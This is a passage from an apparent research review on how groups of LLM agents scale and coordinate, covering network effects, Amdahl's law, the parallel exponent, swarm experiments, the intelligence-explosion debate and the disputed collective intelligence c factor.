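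Conformity also depends on the network. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) simulated 1,000 agents deciding whether to share political posts. Each agent ran a small open-weight model and saw how many of its contacts had shared a post. An agent shared the post at most 1% of the time when 2 of its 10 contacts had, but between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post, when the same fraction of a larger network, 20 of 100 contacts, had.

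The network therefore changed how far posts spread, even though every agent ran the same model. Predictions that ignored how many contacts each agent had were wrong, and the errors were larger when some agents had far more contacts than others. Measurements from a fully connected group, like De Marzo's, may not apply to an organisation in which a few coordinators hear from hundreds of agents and the rest hear from a handful.

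### What a test of one organisation can establish

Let S(o, B) be the expected score of a set of copies under organisation o with token budget B. What the copies can achieve together is the best score over all possible organisations:

C(B) = maxₒ S(o, B).

Testing one organisation gives a lower bound on C(B). A high score shows that the copies can do the task, but copies that score low might still be able to do it if organised differently.

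A group can always give the whole job and the whole budget to a single copy and leave the others idle, so the best organisation is never worse than one agent. Kim and colleagues' PlanCraft results therefore show only that four particular ways of dividing the work were harmful. A group that recognised when not to divide the work would have done as well as a single agent.

The same reasoning doesn't give a lower bound on the interaction gain, because the independent baseline can improve too. A tester who tries fifty organisations for the group but uses the first prompt that comes to mind for the separate agents may find a gain that better prompting would erase. Both sides need a similar amount of tuning, on tasks that the final test doesn't reuse. (The best of many noisy scores also tends to be partly luck, which calls for a statistical correction.)

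Nobody can try every organisation, but the experiments above suggest where to start. A reasonable first set would include one agent with the full budget, an appointed hub that receives facts word for word, a coordinator that divides up the material, and agents that work separately between occasional exchanges. The model can then propose others. In He and colleagues' experiment, instructions the model wrote from the rules alone did about as well as the researchers' hub, so this part of the search can take little work. Each new model needs its own search, since an organisation that helps one model may not help another.

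For some tasks, a tester can estimate how much the group's score could still improve. On a hidden profile, they can compare the group with one agent that has all the facts. Most open-ended problems have no such reference point. When a laboratory reports that a thousand copies failed to carry out a dangerous task, the result means little unless the laboratory also reports which ways of organising the copies it tried and how much effort it put into improving them.

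## How performance grows with the number of agents

A laboratory that has found a good way to organise a hundred copies will want to know what ten thousand could do. The answer depends on what the laboratory measures, because "more agents do better" can describe three different curves.

### Throughput, speed and difficulty

The throughput curve shows how many separate tasks the agents finish per hour. If one agent fixes a small software bug in an hour, a hundred agents with a bug each will fix about a hundred in that time without communicating. The speed curve shows how quickly the agents finish a single task. The difficulty curve shows how hard a task they can solve. It is the only one that shows a new level of capability, because gains in throughput or speed only mean that the agents finish sooner what one agent could finish with enough time.

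Let A(N, t) be the average score of N agents after t hours on the same tasks. To plot speed, a tester picks a target score and records how soon each group reaches it. To show that a group can do something beyond one agent's ability, the tester has to find that

A(N, t) > maxₜ′ A(1, t′),

which means that the group scores higher than one agent ever does, however long that agent works. Experimenters rarely let the single agent run long enough to check this. Even a group that passes may owe its success to repeated attempts, so the tester still needs the independent baseline to find out whether interaction helped.

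A large enough gain in speed can look like a new capability. A problem that would take one agent forty years is out of its reach for most purposes, and a group that solves it in two months has achieved something important. But a single agent on much faster chips could do the same. Faster chips would not help with a task that one agent could not finish in any amount of time.

### Steps that have to wait

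Epoch AI quotes Anthropic's statement that working in parallel cut Claude Research's time on complex questions by up to 90%. Several agents can search at once, but the agent that writes the report has to wait for them. Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, shows how much such waiting matters. If a share s of the work has to happen in sequence and N agents divide the rest perfectly, then

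speed-up = 1 / [s + (1 − s)/N].

Under Amdahl's law, if a tenth of the work is sequential, ten agents are 5.3 times as fast as one, a hundred are 9.2 times as fast, and the speed-up can't exceed ten however many agents are added. The formula is the same as the one for the effective number of agents, with the sequential share in place of the error correlation. Anthropic's largest cut in time was 90%, a tenfold speed-up, so by this law at most a tenth of the work on those questions was sequential.

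Most large projects consist of many steps that depend on each other. Chai (2026), in *Predictable Swarm Scaling*, simulates groups of agents on such projects. A typical simulated project has about 723 steps in 17 layers, and agents can start a step only after the steps it depends on are finished. Chai fitted these dependencies to two real searches for better ways to train AI models. With Chai's average step times, one agent would need roughly 3,000 units of time to finish the project, and the longest chain of dependent steps takes more than 90 units. Adding agents could therefore make the project at most about 30 times faster.

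Chai scores each simulated run by its coverage, which is the share of steps completed, and by the value of the best step completed. The two scores can diverge. In the real search for a way to train language models, the best recipe lay 94% of the way down the layers. Agents that complete many early steps in parallel raise coverage quickly, but reaching the best recipe still requires working through a long chain of steps.

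Trammell (2026), Epoch AI's head of economics, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that the same problem limits research in general. The paper gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, install them, test them and then start again with what they have learned. Two research teams that happen to do the same work also achieve little more than one team would, since a second copy of a discovery is worth almost nothing.

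Better tools can reduce how much of the work has to wait. Trammell's engineers, for example, could test many changes at once with an accurate enough simulator of the production line. A speed curve therefore depends on the agents' tools as well as the task.

### The parallel exponent

Amdahl's law assumes that agents waste no effort on the work they divide among themselves. Real agents duplicate each other's work, wait for messages and undo each other's changes. The parallel exponent, λ, sums up these losses in one number. In a given time, N agents do N^λ times as much work as one agent. If λ is 1, nothing is lost, and if it is 0, extra agents add nothing. At λ = 0.6, a hundred agents do about 16 times as much work as one, and ten thousand do about 250 times as much.

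Economists have long used such an exponent for human researchers, and call it the "stepping on toes" parameter. *Import AI 475* (Clark, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord has applied it to swarms, large groups of AI agents working in parallel. According to Ord, using ten times as many agents improves performance as much as giving one agent three to five times as many tokens, which puts λ between about 0.5 and 0.7. In Ord's example, a swarm of four needed about twice as many tokens in total as one agent to reach the same performance. Each of the four therefore used about half as many tokens as the single agent, and since they ran at the same time, they could in theory finish in half the time. Using four times as many agents would then double the speed, which makes λ 0.5.

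In general, if one agent needs T tokens for a task, N agents need T / N^λ each, or T × N^(1−λ) in total. The table shows example values for λ = 0.6.

| Agents | Time, compared with one agent | Total tokens, compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1/4 | 2.5 times |
| 100 | 1/16 | 6.3 times |
| 10,000 | 1/250 | 40 times |

Ord concludes that the main reason to use a swarm is speed. Someone who isn't in a hurry would do better to give all the tokens to one agent, as long as that agent can still make good use of them.

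A tester can estimate λ by comparing how quickly the score rises with one agent's working time and with the number of agents. Suppose one agent gains 10 points whenever its working time increases tenfold, and a group working for a fixed time gains 6 points whenever its membership increases tenfold. Increasing the number of agents tenfold then raises the score as much as multiplying one agent's working time by 10^0.6, or about four, so λ is 0.6.

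The method fails if the single agent stops improving. If it reaches 50% after a day and stays there, no amount of further work would let it match a group that scores 60%, so λ is undefined. Yet that result would show that the group has a new capability. An estimate of λ therefore applies only to work that one agent could eventually have done alone.

### Growth, levelling off and decline

Three recent experiments found quite different curves for performance against the number of agents. *Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested the largest groups, using the five hardest tasks from ProgramBench. In these tasks, agents rebuild an existing program from scratch, without internet access, so that it behaves like the original. The programs included FFmpeg, which processes video and audio, and pandoc, which converts documents between formats. Every agent ran GPT-5.6-sol, and every group had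 six hours.

The groups had no coordinator. Each agent picked a piece of work, announced its choice, tested the result and merged it into the shared code. The table shows the share of tests the finished programs passed.

| Agents | Average of the five programs | Pandoc |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.3% | 33.9% |
| 8 | 20.7% | |
| 32 | 26.5% | |
| 128 | 28.8% | 50.9% |
| 1,024 | | 55.1% |

Larger groups also reached the same score sooner. On pandoc, 128 agents had passed 30% of the tests by the half-hour checkpoint and 8 agents by the 90-minute checkpoint, while one agent took more than two hours. Increasing the number of agents sixteenfold, from 8 to 128, made the group about three times as fast. This implies a λ of about 0.4, a little below Ord's range, though the estimate is rough because the checkpoints were half an hour apart.

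Zhan and colleagues fixed the time at six hours, so 128 agents had 768 working hours in total, 128 times as many as one agent. Their result is good evidence that a group can get further than one agent before a deadline. It doesn't show whether one agent could have got as far by working for 768 hours, or 32 days.

In *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2026) plotted scores against tokens instead. They wanted to keep the amount each agent read from growing with the number of agents, as it does when every agent reads a shared board. So their agents posted findings to a database and searched it when they needed something. Each search returned only a few messages and favoured those that later messages had cited.

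With Qwen3.5-9B, going from one agent to sixteen raised accuracy from 38.1% to 65.3% on research in a large document collection, and from 24.0% to 56.0% on formal proofs. On software repair, the gains levelled off after eight agents whether the agents worked together or separately, which suggests that the remaining problems were too hard for the model. Qi and colleagues report that groups kept improving in further tests with up to 128 agents.

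These results are better evidence that interaction helps, because the groups beat separate agents at similar token budgets on all four benchmarks. On software repair, four agents with the database solved 80.0% of problems using 15.3 million tokens per problem, while eight separate agents needed 28.3 million to match them. An older design with a shared board, for which He and colleagues had found no such advantage, also did badly here. On document research, sixteen agents with the board scored 26.0%, while eight agents with the database scored 60.0% using about as many tokens.

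Some of the advantage does not depend on other agents, since even a single agent did better when it could use the database as a private notebook. The fourth benchmark, in which agents had to find contradictions planted in software manuals, also makes large groups look better than they are. It had no penalty for false reports, so a group could raise its score just by reporting more. Every agent also had the same step limit, so sixteen agents could take more steps in total than one could.

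Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* that adding agents eventually reduced performance. They tested older open-weight models by having one to eight copies of the same model discuss multiple-choice questions for three rounds. The copies took turns, each reading the whole conversation before replying, and the first copy then wrote the answer. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters got worse as the group grew, while models with about 70 billion typically improved at first and then declined.

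Li and colleagues padded all the conversations to the same length with filler text to rule out length alone as the cause of the decline. Qwen2.5-72B still answered 61% of algebra questions correctly with two agents, 73% with four and 65% with eight. But each subject had only 17 questions, each asked three times, so the fall from 73% to 65% is a difference of four answers out of 51. A peak at an intermediate group size is also likely to appear by chance, since the highest of eight scores would fall there three times out of four even if group size made no difference. Llama-3.1-70B's drop of 27 points on logical reasoning between one agent and eight is harder to attribute to chance.

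The three experiments differed in so many ways that their results don't really conflict.

| Experiment | Work | What each agent read | Cost comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues | Rebuilding large programs | Announcements, and shared findings it could search | Equal time | Growth to 1,024 agents |
| Qi and colleagues | Research, proofs, repair, finding contradictions | A few search results at a time | Scores plotted against tokens | Growth, but levelling off on repair |
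| Li and colleagues | Multiple-choice questions | The whole conversation | Neither time nor tokens fixed | A peak, then decline |

Agents can divide the work of building a document converter, which has hundreds of separate features, but they can't divide a multiple-choice question. The amount of reading also grows quickly if agents reread all earlier messages before writing each new one. In three rounds of discussion, two agents write 6 messages and reread earlier ones 15 times, while eight agents write 24 messages and reread earlier ones 276 times. Four times as many agents do about eighteen times as much reading, and every wrong or contradictory message reaches all of them.

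### Does a swarm add intelligence or only speed?

The writer Ramez Naam thinks that using more agents mostly adds speed. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), he argues that parallel agents can solve many problems sooner, but that their gains on harder problems shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. He therefore doubts that even billions of copies of today's models would keep making breakthroughs on the hardest problems.

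Naam argues against the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do AI research and produce better AI researchers, speeding up progress again and again. Models that predict such an explosion are based on far larger gains from parallel agents than researchers have measured in experiments. When Naam extends the assumed and measured curves to a billion agents, they differ by orders of magnitude. Naam concedes that there is little data and that better ways of dividing problems could change this result.

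Naam also points out that OpenAI's token use per researcher rose 124-fold, while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. This shows that using more tokens doesn't necessarily produce much more research. It is weak evidence about the effect of adding agents, though, because experiments also need chips, and a researcher can use more tokens without using more agents.

Ord also finds diminishing returns but is more worried by the result. Clark reports that Ord had hoped λ for AI agents would be lower, which would have made an intelligence explosion less likely.

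The two views can be reconciled because Naam is asking how much harder a problem the group can solve, while Ord is asking how much work it can do. In the earlier example, one agent gains 10 points from each tenfold increase in work, and λ is 0.6. Ten thousand agents do 250 times as much work as one and score 24 points higher. Gaining another 24 points would require increasing the number of agents to a hundred million. Ord would still see an enormous research effort, despite the steeply diminishing returns Naam would see in the scores.

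The disagreement is then about how progress depends on research effort. According to Trammell, standard growth models assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. On that assumption, a 250-fold increase in effort would transform a field. Trammell considers the assumption implausible because a field can absorb only so much work at once. Trammell still thinks that automated research would probably lead to an explosion, but that its timing would also depend on how fast people and AI systems get better at dividing and coordinating the work.

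Zhan and colleagues interpret their results more boldly than Naam or Ord. They call the number of agents a new way to scale AI that can expand "the frontier of general intelligence." They cite both the scores and how the agents organised themselves despite having the same instructions. Groups of eight agreed on how their pieces of code should fit together. In groups of 128, agents chose reviewers with relevant experience. Among the 1,024, several specialised in merging other agents' work, so an agent with work to merge could ask a few of them and use whichever replied first.

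The gains shrank while the organisation became more elaborate. On pandoc, each doubling of the group added about 2.4 points on average up to 128 agents and about 1.4 points after that. The experiment supports the claim that large groups help when time is short. To support the claim about intelligence, Zhan and colleagues would have to let a single agent work until it stopped improving and show that the group still did better. The other two experiments didn't make that comparison either, so Naam's pessimism about harder problems also goes beyond their results.

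### Reporting a growth curve

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, plots a model's score against the money, time or tokens it uses. For a group, the curve depends on which of these is chosen. Plotting the score against time shows what the group can do before a deadline, while plotting it against total tokens shows whether another arrangement would have achieved more with the same computing power. Testers can get both curves from the same runs if they record the score, time and tokens used at regular intervals.

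Both plots should include one agent that runs for as long as it keeps improving. METR still draws agents' scores as flattening sooner than people's as spending rises, but *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) describes models that keep improving well beyond the most computing power they used on any task in training. If experimenters stopped such a model after a few hours, a group could appear to have a new capability when it was only faster.

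Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same well-defined research problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. Fixing the period matters because research gets harder as it advances, and a tester could otherwise mistake the added difficulty for a limit on how many agents can usefully work at once. Repeating the experiment with better coordination tools would show how far those tools raise the limit.

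Extending a curve beyond the sizes tested is risky even when it fits well. If 2% of a task is sequential, Amdahl's law makes a hundred agents about four times as fast as ten, and so does a power law with λ = 0.6. A tester who had tried only those two sizes couldn't tell the two laws apart. Yet going from a hundred agents to ten thousand would give a further sixteenfold speed-up under the power law and only a 1.5-fold speed-up under Amdahl's law.

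The effect of uncertainty about λ also grows with the size of the group. Ord's range is a factor of three to five for each tenfold increase in agents. This gives a factor of about 80 to 625 for ten thousand agents, about as many as OpenAI used on the fluid-flow problem, and about 20,000 to 2 million for the billion agents in Naam's comparison.

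## Whether groups have a general ability that one factor can measure

A growth curve describes only one kind of work, but Bostrom's definition of a collective superintelligence requires superior performance across many domains. A thousand copies that rebuild software well may still be mediocre at negotiating a contract. Nobody can test every domain, so it would help to know whether groups that do well on a few tasks tend to do well on others.

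In 1904, Charles Spearman reported that people who are good at one kind of mental task are usually good at others, and proposed a single general ability, g, to explain it. In 2010, a team led by Anita Woolley reported a similar factor for groups, which they called the c factor. Researchers still disagree about whether the c factor exists, and their reasons matter for AI because groups of agents raise the same measurement problems.

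### How to extract a factor

To look for a general ability, a researcher gives many groups the same set of tasks and calculates the correlation between each pair of tasks. A positive correlation between puzzles and brainstorming means that the groups that solved more puzzles also tended to have more ideas. Factor analysis then finds the single number for each group that best accounts for all these correlations at once. The model is

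score of group i on task j = μⱼ + λⱼcᵢ + εᵢⱼ.

Here μⱼ is the average score on task j, cᵢ is group i's level on the factor, and the loading λⱼ is how strongly the score on task j depends on the factor. The error εᵢⱼ covers everything else, such as luck and skills that only this task needs.

Researchers usually rescale each task's scores to a variance of 1, and define the factor to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The square of a task's loading is then the share of its variance that the factor explains. Under the model, the correlation between scores on two tasks is the product of the tasks' loadings, so tasks with loadings of 0.7 and 0.4 should correlate at 0.28.

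Most studies report how much of the variance in all the tasks together the first factor explains. If k tasks all correlate with each other at r, where r isn't negative, that share is

[1 + (k − 1)r] / k.

When five tasks correlate at 0.28, the first factor explains 42% of the variance in scores. Even with five unrelated tasks it explains 20%, because the first factor can always explain at least as much variance as one task contributes. In a small sample, chance correlations raise the share further. Researchers estimate this increase by running the same calculation on random numbers, a method called parallel analysis.

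### The 2010 study

In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) tested 699 people. In their first study, 40 groups of three worked together for up to five hours. The groups brainstormed, solved visual puzzles, made moral judgements, planned a shopping trip and typed text together. They then played checkers against a computer. This was the criterion task, a separate task that the factor should predict if it is general. The second study had 152 groups of two to five people, and its criterion task was designing a building.

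| | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained by the first factor | 43% | 44% |
| Variance explained by the second factor | 18% | 20% |
| First factor, without variance specific to single tasks | 31% | 35% |
| Effect of c on the criterion task | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Effect of members' average intelligence on the criterion task | 0.08 | 0.05 |

The last two rows are standardised effects from a calculation that included both c and intelligence. Parallel analysis suggested that, with five tasks, chance could produce a first factor explaining up to about 28% of the variance, well below the observed 43%. The observed figures are also typical of individuals, for whom psychologists usually find that the first factor explains 30% to 50% of the variance.

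The members' own intelligence mattered surprisingly little. Across both studies, c correlated at only 0.15 with the members' average intelligence and at 0.19 with the cleverest member's. Average intelligence therefore accounted for about 2% of the variation in c. If this is right, a group's general ability comes mostly from how its members work together, and an organisation could raise it without hiring cleverer people.

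Woolley and colleagues supported this by comparing individuals with groups on the building task. Among 63 people who did it alone, intelligence correlated with performance at 0.33. Among groups, members' average intelligence correlated with performance at 0.18, which was not statistically significant. But the difference between the two correlations is small enough to be due to chance, so the comparison is weak evidence that intelligence matters less in groups.

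They also looked for what might cause a high c. Groups scored higher on c if their members were better at judging emotions from photographs of eyes (a correlation of 0.26), and lower if a few people did most of the talking (−0.41). Groups with a larger share of women also scored higher (0.23), apparently because women did better on the eyes test. Group cohesion, motivation and satisfaction did not predict c.

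These are correlations across groups, and nobody assigned groups to share the talking equally. A group may talk more evenly because all its members have something to contribute. In a typical AI debate, the software gives every agent a turn in every round, but in He and colleagues' experiments, debating groups did worse than groups that forwarded their private facts. This suggests that if equal turns help people, it is probably because they bring out what each person knows.

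### Whether other researchers find it

Jordan Barlow and Alan Dennis repeated the experiment online and described it in *'Collective intelligence' is not necessarily present in virtual groups* (LSE Business Review, 2017). They had 324 people in 86 groups work on four tasks over text chat. The average correlation between tasks was −0.05, and no single factor emerged. They had first given the same tasks to 91 people working alone. Those people's scores did share a common factor, which correlated at 0.32 with an intelligence test. Barlow and Dennis concluded that Woolley's factor is an ability to work well face to face.

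Woolley's collaborators had already reported results that count against this explanation. *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) lists an experiment by Engel and colleagues in which 32 groups talked in person and 36 used text chat. The first factor explained 49% of the variance for the groups that talked and 41% for those that typed. Rowe and colleagues suspect the problem was Barlow and Dennis's tasks, which were few and which nobody had validated as tests of mental ability. This is only partly convincing, because the same tasks did measure something general in individuals.

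Credé and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalysed six published samples. One of their three criticisms was that the factor explains little of the variance on many of the tasks. The squared loadings from Woolley's first study support this. The factor accounts for 53% of the variance in visual puzzles and 48% in typing, but only 13% in moral judgement and 10% in brainstorming.

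In *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) replied that Credé and Howardson had misinterpreted the evidence. Rowe and colleagues' review defends c more specifically. The average squared loading across eight samples was about 30%, but a standard test of individual intelligence gave the same figure in one of those samples. So anyone who rejects c because of this figure would also have to reject g in that sample.

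Credé and Howardson also argued that groups that barely tried may have inflated the correlations. A group that makes little effort will do badly on every task, and a few such groups are enough to make scores on all the tasks correlate. The scores in Woolley's first study are skewed in the way this would produce. The worst group was 2.67 standard deviations below average on c, while the best was only 1.56 above. But one extreme group out of 40 is weak evidence, and Woolley, Kim and Malone say the data don't support the low-effort explanation.

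The same problem would arise with AI agents, whose effort is mostly the number of tokens they use. If some groups could use more tokens than others, they would probably do better on many tasks, and the resulting factor would measure token use. Giving every group the same token budget prevents this.

The last criticism is about members' individual abilities. The same three people do all the tasks, so a clever trio will tend to do well on each one even if its members add nothing to each other's work. Credé and Howardson used simulations to show that individual abilities could account for most of the correlation between group scores. Woolley's team replied that the simulation's assumptions didn't match most of the tasks that groups had actually done, according to *Collective intelligence in teams* (Janssens, Meslec and Leenders, 2022).

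The largest study in favour of c, *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021), came three years later and combined 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. Scores on different tasks correlated at 0.27 on average, and the factor explained 44% of the variance, almost exactly as in 2010. The samples included students, soldiers, online gamers and workers.

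Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, object that all 22 studies were by the same research team and used its own set of tasks, the MIT battery, and that most studies with other tests reached different conclusions. A large sample doesn't answer this objection, because if the battery's tasks happen to draw on similar skills, testing another thousand groups will only measure that similarity more precisely.

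Rowe and colleagues' 2021 review covers 19 samples, seven of them from researchers not connected with Woolley. Woolley and her co-authors reproduced the factor in every attempt, while every independent attempt failed at least in part. This pattern is awkward for supporters of the factor, but the failures varied widely, and some of the independent studies found a strong common factor but explained it differently.

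Another meta-analysis overstates the case against a general factor. In *Clarifying the Structure of Collective Intelligence in Teams*, Graf, Gimpel and Barlow (2019) pooled 13 studies of 745 groups and sorted the tasks into five types. The average correlation between types was close to zero, and they found three separate factors, for generating ideas, resolving conflicts and carrying out tasks.

This is hard to reconcile with the original data. In 12 samples, mostly the same ones, Rowe and colleagues found that 163 of 171 correlations were positive, with an average of about 0.25. Correlations like these can't average to zero unless the analysis changes them substantially. Graf and colleagues adjusted the correlations for how the groups communicated, and their result probably depends on that adjustment.

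### Whether it is only the members' intelligence

In *Smart groups of smart people*, Bates and Gupta (2017) ran three new studies with 312 people and found a strong common factor. But contrary to Woolley's conclusion, individual IQ explained around 80% of the differences between groups, which left little for interaction to explain.

The distance between 2% and 80% is far too large to blame on noise in the tests. Five tasks with an average correlation of 0.28 give a total score with a reliability of about 0.66. This means that if the same groups took five other tasks of the same kind, the two totals would correlate at 0.66. Noise of this size hides part of any true relationship. If the individual intelligence test had a reliability of 0.8, the observed correlation of 0.15 would correspond to a true one of

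0.15 / √(0.66 × 0.8) ≈ 0.21.

Explaining 80% of the variance would require a correlation of about 0.9.

The choice of tasks is a better explanation. Bates and Gupta gave groups problems from intelligence tests, such as filling in missing letters and completing visual patterns. These problems usually have a right answer, and one member who finds it can often convince the others. Woolley's groups had to divide up their typing and agree on a shopping plan, where a clever member can do less to make up for the others. Each result may be roughly right for the tasks used in that study.

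Later evidence falls between Woolley's result and Bates and Gupta's, though closer to Woolley's. In Rowe and colleagues' 2021 review, members' average IQ correlated with the group factor at 0.10 in studies by Woolley's team and at 0.32 in two independent samples. Even the higher correlation explains only about 10% of the differences between groups on that factor. These are raw correlations, whereas Bates and Gupta's 80% comes from a statistical model that separates ability from measurement error.

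Riedl and colleagues agree that individual skill matters but rank it below how well groups collaborate. According to Janssens and colleagues, the measure of collaboration covered how well a group coordinated its work and matched contributions to members' skills. If this measure came from the same tasks as the group's score, the two would be correlated partly because a group that does well on a task also tends to look well coordinated on it.

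Random assignment also makes intelligence look less important than it might be elsewhere. When researchers form groups of three at random, the groups' average IQs vary about 58% as much as individual IQs do (1/√3), because clever and less clever members tend to balance out. These smaller differences in intelligence explain less of the variation in group performance. An employer who puts the best people in one team would create much larger differences, as would a developer who builds one group from a strong model and another from a weak one.

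The 2021 review also tested whether c predicts how groups do on other tasks. In eight samples with 857 groups, the average correlation between c and performance on criterion tasks was 0.26, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.40. This is higher than the correlation for average IQ (0.06), but c explains only about 7% of the variation in performance. The correlations ranged from −0.15, for learning in video-game teams, to 0.58, for learning to coordinate in an economic game. All but one of the samples came from Woolley's team.

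Rowe and colleagues were wary of concluding that c predicts group performance better than members' IQ does. Three earlier meta-analyses had found an average correlation of 0.28 between members' IQ and group performance, about the same as for c. The studies in their own review had used different tests for individuals and for groups, and that difference might explain a weak correlation between individual and group scores.

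### Why the studies disagree

In a 2024 study, Rowe and colleagues gave 85 students, in 29 groups, tests that were closer to ordinary intelligence tests. Two factors fitted the data better than one, and they resemble the familiar division of individual intelligence into acquired knowledge and the ability to solve new problems. Individual and collective measures both correlated moderately, at 0.40 to 0.47, with the students' grades on group assignments.

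The table compares this result with earlier ones, using figures from the 2021 review, which already included the 29 groups.

| Sample | Groups | First factor | Researchers' conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woolley and colleagues, study 1 | 40 | 43% | One general factor |
| Engel and colleagues, text chat | 36 | 41% | One general factor |
| Barlow and Dennis | 86 | 42% | No general factor |
| Bates and Gupta, study 2 | 40 | 50% | Mostly members' IQ |
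| Rowe and colleagues | 29 | 41% | Two factors |

The first factor explains about the same share of the variance in all five samples, so that share can't settle the dispute. Barlow and Dennis found 42% even though their tasks hardly correlated. With three or four tasks, the first factor explains 25% to 33% of the variance even when scores are unrelated, and negative correlations raise that share just as positive ones do. A tester should therefore check the individual correlations before reporting a general ability.

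Adding or removing a few tasks can also change the number of factors. In the 2024 battery, two vocabulary tests loaded only 0.24 and 0.14 on the common factor, while a test of memory and attention loaded 0.92. Without the vocabulary tests, one factor might have been enough. According to Rowe and colleagues, Graf-Drasch and colleagues found that well-structured tasks, such as logic puzzles and numerical problems, involve a single factor, but that planning, creative work and conflicts involve several.

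Small samples make these choices less certain. With 29 groups, two unrelated tasks will often show a correlation of 0.2 in either direction by chance, and the choice between one factor and two depends on differences of about that size. With 40 groups, an observed correlation of 0.28 is compatible with a true value from zero to above 0.5.

Woolley's side has since moved partway towards its critics. In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) reanalysed the 22 studies. Of the models they tried, the one that fit best had a general factor above three others, for collective memory, attention and reasoning. It fit best for established groups that had had time to learn to work together.

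There is fairly good evidence that group scores on different tasks tend to correlate, since independent researchers usually find these correlations too. The evidence is much weaker on whether the correlations reflect one ability, and on whether that ability belongs to the group or to its members.

### A factor measures differences, not level

Even if Woolley were right on every point in this dispute, the c factor couldn't show that a group of AI agents is superhuman, because it only measures each group relative to the others tested.

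To see why, add the same amount a to every group's score on a task. The model becomes

score = (μⱼ + a) + λⱼcᵢ + εᵢⱼ.

Adding the same amount to every group's score on a task raises the task average but doesn't change the correlations, the loadings or any group's c. Suppose three groups score 20, 30 and 40 on each task, so the third has the highest c. If they scored 70, 80 and 90 instead, each group's c would be the same. But if human experts score 60, all three groups are below expert level in the first case and above it in the second.

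An IQ score has the same limitation. Test designers set the average at 100, so if everyone became twice as good at every question and the designers recalibrated the test, the average would still be 100. Showing that a group beats people requires people to do the same tasks, ideally scored on a common scale.

For the same reason, c can't show an interaction gain. Janssens and colleagues distinguish research on the c factor from research on synergy, which examines whether a team does better than its members would alone. Both are called collective intelligence, but a group can have one without the other. In brainstorming experiments, real groups usually produce fewer ideas than the same number of people working apart. Groups that produce more ideas than other groups would still get a higher c, even if every group would have done better by splitting up.

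### What the factor would measure in AI groups

No published study seems to have extracted a c factor from groups of AI agents. Li and colleagues cite Woolley's work as a model for their Superminds Test, but they use structured tasks to test a society of agents instead of comparing many groups. *AGC-Bench* (2026) reports a "c-factor" for 83 AI models, but the c stands for creativity, and the models worked alone.

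If researchers built each group from a different model, the factor would probably measure mostly how good the models are. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed the scores of 156 individual models on ten well-known benchmarks and found that one factor explained 75% of the variance, far more than g usually explains in people. Five copies of the strongest model would beat five copies of the weakest on nearly everything, even if the copies never communicated. Bates and Gupta give the same explanation for human groups, and it is even more plausible for AI because models differ much more in ability than randomly formed groups of students do.

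Task choice affects the results for single models too. *CogBattery* (2026) used tasks from human cognitive psychology, and the first component explained 39% of the variance instead of 75%. That component still correlated at 0.80 with the logarithm of model size. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two earlier studies that disagreed about the number of factors. One found three factors among 29 models, while the other used a much larger collection and found one factor that affected every benchmark and a second, narrower one.

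A tester can reduce the influence of individual ability by scoring teamwork only on problems that each model can solve alone. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) does this with 240 tasks covering eight aspects of teamwork, such as refusing an unsafe shortcut and checking a weaker model's work. General capability still predicted much of the overall score, but models with nearly the same capability differed by up to 11 points as teammates, which suggests that teamwork is partly a separate skill. That is the largest gap among many pairs, so a typical gap must be smaller.

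With copies of a single model, the differences in individual ability disappear altogether. Suppose forty groups of copies all have the same weights, instructions, organisation and budget. They then have the same underlying ability, and their scores differ only by luck. Luck on one task doesn't carry over to the next, so the true correlation between tasks is zero and there is no factor to find. (Groups that remember earlier tasks could be an exception, since an early success might teach one group a better way to work.)

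A factor can therefore appear among groups of copies only if the groups are organised differently. The tester would run the same copies under many organisations and treat each organisation as a "group." The factor would then show whether some ways of organising copies are better in general. The results of Kim and colleagues, described earlier, allow a first look at this question. They compared a single agent with independent, centralised and decentralised groups, and the table shows how average scores on five benchmarks correlate across these four organisations.

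| | Office tasks | Web research | Minecraft | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 0.02 | 0.03 | −0.80 | −0.32 |
| Office tasks | | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Web research | | | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| Minecraft | | | | 0.79 |

Four of the benchmarks correlate positively with each other, mainly because the independent group did worst on all of them. Financial analysis doesn't fit this pattern, since the single agent did worst there and best in Minecraft. A factor extracted from these numbers would mostly reflect the poor results of joining separate answers without a vote. Four organisations are far too few to draw a conclusion, but the negative correlations show why a tester shouldn't assume that one organisation suits every kind of work.

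### Separating the model from the organisation

With several models and several organisations, a tester can estimate the contribution of each. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) does something similar for single coding agents, each of which combines a language model with a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and instructions. It treats an agent's ability as the sum of the two. In its simplest form, such a model is

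P(success) = 1 / [1 + e^−(a + b − d)],

where a is the ability of the language model, b is what the scaffold adds, and d is the difficulty of the task. Since each model appears with several scaffolds and each scaffold with several models, the method can estimate a and b separately. It can also predict how a new combination will do. For groups of agents, b could stand for the organisation.

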